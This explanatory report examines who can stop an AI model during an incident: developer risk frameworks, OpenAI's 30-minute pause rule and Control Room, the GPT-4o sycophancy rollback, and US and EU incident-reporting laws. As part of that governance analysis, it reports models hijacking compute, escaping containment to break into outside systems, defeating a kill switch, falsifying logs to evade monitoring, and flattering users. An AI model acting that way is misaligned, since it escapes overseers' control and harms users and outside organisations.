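# Who decides to stop an AI model during an incident: developers, governments and the transfer of authority between them

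## The decisions at stake and what it means to hand one over

A company that runs an AI model can restrict it, pause it, return to an earlier version or take it out of service. It may need to do so during an incident, which is an event in which a model causes harm, escapes its intended limits or shows a serious risk of doing either. The choice usually falls first to the developer, the company that trained the model and controls its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it). Governments are now acquiring powers over the same choice, chiefly for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Leaving a model running may allow further harm, but shutting it down needlessly takes it away from emergency services, power companies and ordinary businesses that may depend on it.

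*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical incident in which someone has to make this choice. A language model with internet access has been in public use for a week. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests start to get answers unrelated to the question, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. An automatic limit cuts off all but a short list of essential customers. The security team on duty notices that the stray answers all concern biology, and by five o'clock it concludes that a hacker has broken into the service. While the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, the team lead consults the written response plan, decides that the risk justifies an emergency shutdown without further approval, and alerts contacts in government and at the companies that supply the computing power. The team later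 discovers that the model itself was the hacker. A user had asked one copy of it to develop a universal antiviral drug, and that copy had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

The team lead had to act before anyone knew the cause. The government learned of the shutdown but had no part in the decision.

### Six steps, and who can hold them

Six steps make up an incident decision, and a different person or body can hold each one:

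1. Detect: software, staff or customers notice that the model is behaving abnormally.
2. Assess: analysts work out whether the alarm is real, how serious it is and what may be causing it.
3. Decide: someone with the authority chooses what to do, which may be nothing.
4. Carry out: engineers apply the chosen measure.
5. Verify: someone checks that the measure has stopped the harm and removed its cause.
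6. Restart: someone authorises the model's return, or rules it out.

O'Brien and colleagues divide much the same work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, a sequence they adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence for catastrophes in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Its "verification" step comes before the response and means confirming that the incident is real, which is part of assessment in the list above.

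Businesses have long divided single decisions among several people. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) offers a theory of why this practice survives. It splits a company's decisions into initiation (proposing something), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. Managers who do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions may serve themselves at the owners' expense. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations control this problem by having different people ratify and monitor decisions from those who propose and implement them. Their subject was the protection of investors, but the reasoning extends to AI incidents, where much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. The theory also gives a reason to leave the decision with the developer, whose security team best understood the stray answers at five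 in the morning. Fama and Jensen found that when only a few people have the relevant knowledge and it is hard to pass on, it is efficient to let them both manage and control the decision.

The decision to restart a model is easier to hand to an outsider than the decision to stop it, because it doesn't have to be made within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. The process was slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

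Care at this step also matters for safety because, as Gruetzemacher points out, lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original situation. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, similarly makes restarting conditional on evidence that the developer has dealt with the whole chain of causes, not just the last weakness the agents exploited. In the invented scenario, the company does not bring back even older versions of the model until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

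The deciding step can belong to many people or to software. On the invented night, software made the first cut when unsatisfactory answers passed 3%. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic responses where a human would be too slow, with a manual route for dangers that preset thresholds don't cover. They also describe the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. They advise developers to write down who has the authority, but leave open how to divide it. This has been slow to settle in practice, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still found incident response for AI "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

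### What a developer can do to a running model

A corrective action is any step that limits a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues called these steps "deployment corrections", and their catalogue, which draws heavily on earlier work on deployment safety, remains a useful starting point. It covers limits on who may use a model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, and ends with shutdown. They treat a return to an earlier version mainly as a fallback for customers, though it can also serve as a correction in its own right. From mildest to most severe, the main options are:

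| Action | What the developer does | Main cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a user or function | Blocks accounts, filters outputs, or removes tools such as web browsing | Some users lose access or features; other routes to harm may stay open | Easy to reverse |
| Slow the service | Caps prompts, users or applications | Legitimate users get less; harm may continue at a lower rate | Easy to reverse |
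| Pause | Temporarily halts training, internal use or public service | Applications that rely on the model may fail | Reversible, though customers may have left |
| Roll back | Replaces the model with an earlier version | Some applications break; the older version may have the same fault | Reversible once the newer version is safe |
| Withdraw | Removes the model from service with no set date of return | The costs of a pause, with no end in sight | Reversible unless the developer destroys the model |

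Stopping a model does more harm when more products depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a widely used model could lead to deaths. They therefore want developers to agree fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, likewise recommends that response plans allow for manual operation and continuity of service. A developer whose contracts guarantee a minimum level of availability may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for extraordinary cases.

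The harm from an incident may be permanent even when the measure taken against it can be reversed. If a user has obtained a design for a pathogen and circulated it widely, closing the account does not recall the design, though tighter limits may stop the next user from getting one. This is a reason to act early, on incomplete evidence, when the possible harm is permanent and the measure is mild. But acting on every alarm has a drawback, because staff who see many false alarms learn to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. That rule is less helpful when nobody knows the cause, as on the invented night, because a narrow restriction may miss it.

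### Published weights and models inside the company

All these actions assume that the developer controls access to the model, but some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The company loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds that copy can also remove the safety features and share the modified model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one can roll back all existing copies, and the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Theft of a closed model's weights creates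 the same problem.

Other companies can still reach some of the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. O'Brien and colleagues add cloud providers, which could detect harmful uses on their own machines and shut them down. None of these companies can reach a copy on a private computer, so the last fully effective chance to stop an open-weight model comes before publication. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights last, so it could still have withheld them during the earlier stages.

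The limit also matters for closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. A developer that withdraws a closed model over a dangerous capability may therefore gain only limited time before a similar capability appears in an open model that nobody can withdraw.

Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves open whether the company keeps using it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This is a normal stage before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.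 Developers may also use models internally without planning to release them. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, with no plans to offer it outside the company.

Internal use of a model needs its own stop decision because its risks and warning signs differ from those of public use. According to Kwon and Casper, internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, which can include changing experimental code and launching training runs. Internal versions also produce none of the outside signals, such as user reports and press coverage, that can alert a regulator to trouble with a public product. Customers' complaints helped raise the alarm on the invented night, but detecting trouble with an internal model depends on the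 developer's own monitoring. Stopping the model may mean halting agents, revoking their credentials and cutting off parts of the network. For high-risk tests, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends setting stop conditions in advance and giving an on-call team authority to halt all related runs.

Unreleased models can be dangerous, and some were involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent for highly advanced systems, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*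 (2026) reported that far less was known about internal deployment decisions than about public releases.

### Four degrees of government involvement

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision and have others carry it out. A handoff is the transfer of that right from a developer to a government, or back again. Much of the contact between the two during an incident involves no handoff at all. A scheme in the Harvard Business Review for clarifying roles within companies distinguishes the people who give input on a decision, those who must agree to it, the one who decides and those who perform it. With simple notification added, the same distinctions give four degrees of government involvement:

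- Being told: the developer informs the government and needs no reply.
- Being consulted: the developer must hear the government's view before acting, but may reject it.
- Having to agree: the developer cannot act without the government's consent.
- Deciding: the government makes the choice, and the developer must comply.

When a government decides, it can override the developer's decision, either to stop a model or to keep it running. The US order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was one such decision. The developer's engineers will often still have to carry out the order, since they control the systems that run the model.

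A government's involvement can change from one step to the next. It might hear about a shutdown only afterwards, yet have to agree before the developer restarts the model. A slow official prolongs the outage if the developer needs consent to restart, but keeps a possibly dangerous model running if the developer needs consent to stop it. Each duty or power also needs a trigger, the condition that brings it into effect, such as a certain level of harm.

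A government body can know about a risk without having the power to act on it, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the results as evidence to help governments decide whether and how to intervene, and says the tests are not "government safety certificates". According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models. Receiving all of that information would not give the institute authority to stop a model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* described the British arrangement as voluntary and said the government had not announced mandatory testing before release. MLex's *UK AI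 model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene over harm.

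## Who inside a developer can stop a model

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which are the best public evidence of who inside each company can decide to stop a model. These frameworks mainly govern the training and release of new models. They describe in detail who approves a release, but most contain little or nothing about who may shut a model down during an incident.

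### The chief executive's decision

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on the company's risk assessment and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Before the two officers decide, the company's experts assess what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft.

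On a plain reading, a plan needs the approval of both, so the officer could veto it. The policy is less clear about whether either of them alone can stop a model already in use, and it has no rule for a disagreement between them.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and may accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive or designee can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so OpenAI's safety lead can advise on a decision but cannot block it.

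At Google DeepMind, committees make the decision. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model that reaches one can go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version named Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework leaves the choice to an unnamed leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

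### What boards and Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Both the board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, described the trigger as a decision based "partly" on such an argument. The current wording, "a major role", seems to set a higher threshold, and someone has to judge whether a given case meets it.

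The Trust has since begun to receive regular briefings and gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. None of these powers lets it order a stop. Its influence over the board's membership may matter more in the long run, but replacing directors takes too long to help during an incident.

OpenAI's board has a more direct power, because it can reverse a decision or impose a different course. It could therefore order the company to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to keep running. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the committee has to learn of the problem first, and the framework gives an overruled adviser no formal right of appeal to it. According to OpenAI's first notice of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), the committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face break-in.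 In its accounts, OpenAI does not credit the committee with any of the pauses that followed.

### Emergencies in the published frameworks

OpenAI's framework covers emergencies in one paragraph. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The paragraph sets no deadline and gives nobody the power to stop the model while the group deliberates. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most incidents would not qualify. In the same version, the company gave safety drills a lower priority and focused on continuous adversarial testing instead.

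Anthropic's policy has no emergency procedure. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These promises concern the pace of development over months. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, but did not say who may decide to do so at short notice. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions an emergency alerting and response system through which employees can report potentially harmful uses of its services, but Anthropic has not published who may act on those reports.

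xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is the most explicit about shutdown. If the company learned of an imminent catastrophic event, it might revoke users' access, notify law enforcement or temporarily shut down the whole system until it had a more targeted response. xAI assigns "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but the document does not give them, or anyone else, the shutdown decision by name.

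| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can block or reverse | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, where marginal risk plays a major role | **Silent**; covers development and release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board | Urgent advice, with no deadline or interim power to stop |
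| Google DeepMind | Safety and research teams | Corporate governance bodies | None named | **Silent**; covers development and release |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Leadership team | None named | **Silent**; covers development and release |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | None named | Temporary full shutdown, with no named decider |

A company may have a procedure that its public framework leaves out. OpenAI has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan separate from its framework, and other developers may have similar plans. Outsiders cannot check what those plans allow, and an employee or official cannot find out whom to call from the published documents. New laws have not displaced these arrangements at OpenAI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and it described the Preparedness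 Framework as still the foundation.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents escaped an internal test and entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI changed who acts first in an incident. Part of the problem was that a warning had not reached the right people. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests after making repairs.

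OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new procedure in August. For the most serious alerts, it works as follows:

1. Monitoring software flags worrying behaviour, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
2. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false.
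4. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.
5. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether it may restart.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the teams pause the training run or evaluation concerned. If the software and the staff each take their full 30 minutes, an hour may pass between the first flag and the pause. OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not publish which positions hold those powers.

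The procedure began with research. The monitoring it relies on covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a stronger model then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a training run, whereas under the company's framework a model keeps running until someone decides to stop it. Uncertainty is enough to stop a run, so staff do not need to understand the cause of a problem before they act. The high threshold that O'Brien and colleagues advised for shutdowns suits training runs less well, because a false alarm there mostly wastes the company's time and computing power.

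OpenAI's stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An incident on 20 September showed why it might not want to rely on people alone. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent had reached the internet from a restricted training environment. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) added that the company's kill switch had failed, and authority to stop a model is of little use without a working switch. The rule's 30 minutes start when staff receive the page, so the 2.5-hour delay does not by itself prove that anyone broke it.

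In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests computing to produce output, the system checks its permission and refuses. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all such requests are refused until Control Room is working again.

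Depending on the severity of the risk, the software can either alert staff or pause the job itself. OpenAI already uses automatic shutdown for some research work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the company now trains models in environments without internet access, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the announcement behind that report, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Control Room does not run the company's public services. 凤凰网 noted that OpenAI has separate arrangements for emergencies in those services and for taking a model down.

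### What executives keep

Under the 30-minute rule, an executive cannot prevent a pause by being slow, absent or undecided, and responders do not have to wake the chief executive before pausing. A junior engineer who halts an expensive run over a false alarm can point to the rule, since OpenAI expects responders to pause. An executive who wants the run to continue must show within half an hour that the alarm is false, or get someone to approve a restart, and whoever approves it can later be asked to justify the decision.

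Executives nevertheless keep most of their authority, because they wrote the shutdown rule and can change it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive all final decisions, and nothing the company has published would prevent the chief executive from ordering a restart soon after a pause. Automatic shutdown moves human judgement to the people who choose the conditions for stopping before the incident and to those who decide on the restart afterwards.

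In summer 2026, OpenAI made stops that were much broader than a response to a single alert. Immediately after the break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed them one by one. It later suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI explained its reasons for these steps at length but did not name the person or body that took them.

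OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. It was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the framework's firmest instruction to stop, but it still depends on the company's own judgement of what a model can do and which safeguards are enough.

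Anthropic appears to rely more on people at this stage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described a system that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff. The article also reported that Anthropic was focusing on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage, rather than on automatic shutdown.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a company stopping a model on its own. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reconstructed the events a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

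Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It watched users' reactions and its own internal signals for two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, about four days after the launch began, it started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the whole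 episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's account attributes the decision to "we" throughout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the rollback, but that doesn't show whether he made the decision or approved one that others had made. No government ordered it. The problem was far below the threshold of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had updated nine days before the launch, so the company did not have to follow the formal path from advisers to chief executive to board.

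Millions of people were using OpenAI's model and could complain about it in public. Engineers also had a trusted earlier version to restore, which left customers with a working product. In a harder case, such as a misbehaving internal model, the company may have neither advantage. The people who judged the launch a success could also judge whether it had failed, and no outsider could have overruled them if they had chosen to wait. OpenAI later promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good.

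### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA took part. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, developers of frontier models should establish four layers of control:

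- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

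None of the four commitments gives a named person or post-holder the power to halt a model. The board committee comes closest, since it could insist on a pause as the remedy for a problem. But it works from reports, which are likely to arrive long after the on-call team has had to act. The commitment adds little on this point for OpenAI, whose board can already reverse the chief executive's decisions. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

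The accord also leaves any decision to stop a model with the companies. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding, and he said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to decide who should be able to stop a model.

### Dissenting staff, and companies outside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

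Employees who want training to stop have no formal power to stop it, but they can report a breach of the rules. At Anthropic, they may report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The company must promptly tell the board if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to show the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns publicly. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework or request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

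These channels suit an employee who thinks the company has broken its own policy, but they are less useful to one who thinks the company has followed it and the model is still too dangerous. That employee can argue, resign or speak publicly, but the chief executive may carry on anyway. The 30-minute rule gives some staff more power, though only over a particular run and after an alert.

Other companies can also stop a model for some of its users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services, and each could cut off access there without waiting for Anthropic to withdraw the model everywhere. Businesses that use AI agents are also acquiring their own switches. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. It blocks the credentials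 that the agent needs.

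## When a developer must tell the government

A developer can detect an incident, pause a model and restart it without telling the government, unless a law requires it to report. In early December 2026, two such laws were in force for frontier models: California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law sets a fixed or approximate deadline for reporting, counted from when the developer learns of the incident.

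### What starts each clock

The three state laws require a report of a "critical safety incident" and define it in nearly the same terms. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, an amendment signed in March brought some of New York's key definitions into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of incident:

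- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

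A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This is a high threshold. If a model breaks into a company's network, injures nobody and causes $10 million in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way described.

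In California, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. In July, Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but only counts from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

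These starting points can produce different deadlines. If staff have good evidence of an incident on a Monday but finish their investigation on Friday, the report would be due in Illinois by Thursday. New York's text joins its two starting points with "or" and does not say that the earlier one applies, so a developer could argue that it had until the following Monday. California's reporting section does not explain what counts as "discovering" an incident, so a developer could make a similar argument there.

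All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then warn the appropriate police force or public safety agency, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The actual numbers of days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it. Except in exceptional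 circumstances, signatories must report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, possibly because an attack may still be spreading.

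| Law | Clock starts | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Can the recipient order corrective action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
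| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 1 January 2027) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |

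### What the recipient can do with a report

The state offices can review a report and pass it to other parts of government, but none of the three laws lets them restrict, pause or withdraw the model. A state's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report. Frontier developers of any size have this duty, but the penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53, from 2025, would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The analysis stressed that the clause concerned disclosure only. SB 1047, a previous California bill, would have required developers to keep that ability.

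New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement covering its ownership and contact details. This condition does not depend on how the model behaves. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

State reports also require little detail. The developer gives the date, why the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could leave out whether the model is still running. The European code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the resulting harm, what the company has done or intends to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. A developer can therefore use its first report to ask for government action. Signatories must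 then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The AI Office can act on the reports it receives. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). These powers could make companies wary of reporting. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

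State officials will also receive some information when nothing has gone wrong. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois will require similar summaries, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous unreleased model before any incident involving it.

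The public will learn much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports begin in 2028, and Illinois has until 2029.

### One incident under all four laws

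Suppose a large developer sells a model in the United States and the EU. At noon on Monday 4 January 2027, its security team discovers that a copy of the model, while doing routine work for the company, falsified its activity logs to avoid monitoring and then broke into another firm's network. Nobody is in physical danger. The team immediately concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which makes the event a critical safety incident in all three states. The break-in also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code.

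If the company takes all the time it has, and weekends count, the authorities first hear of the incident on these dates:

| Latest date for the first report | Authority |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 January, noon | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 7 January, noon | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Saturday 9 January | The EU's AI Office |
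| Tuesday 19 January | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The developer would tell California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, 12 days after it told New York. If it made a similar discovery on Monday 7 December 2026, it would have no duty to tell New York or Illinois. It would have to tell the AI Office by 12 December and California by 22 December.

The type of harm can change the order in which authorities must be told. If the incident put lives at imminent risk, the developer would have to warn an appropriate authority in each state by noon on Tuesday 5 January. If the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the developer would have to report to the AI Office by Wednesday 6 January.

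Even the 72-hour deadlines are slow compared with a company's own response. Under a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's, the developer would have paused the activity on Monday afternoon, and the first ordinary reports could arrive almost three days later. By then officials could no longer influence the decision to stop, though they might still comment on the restart.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

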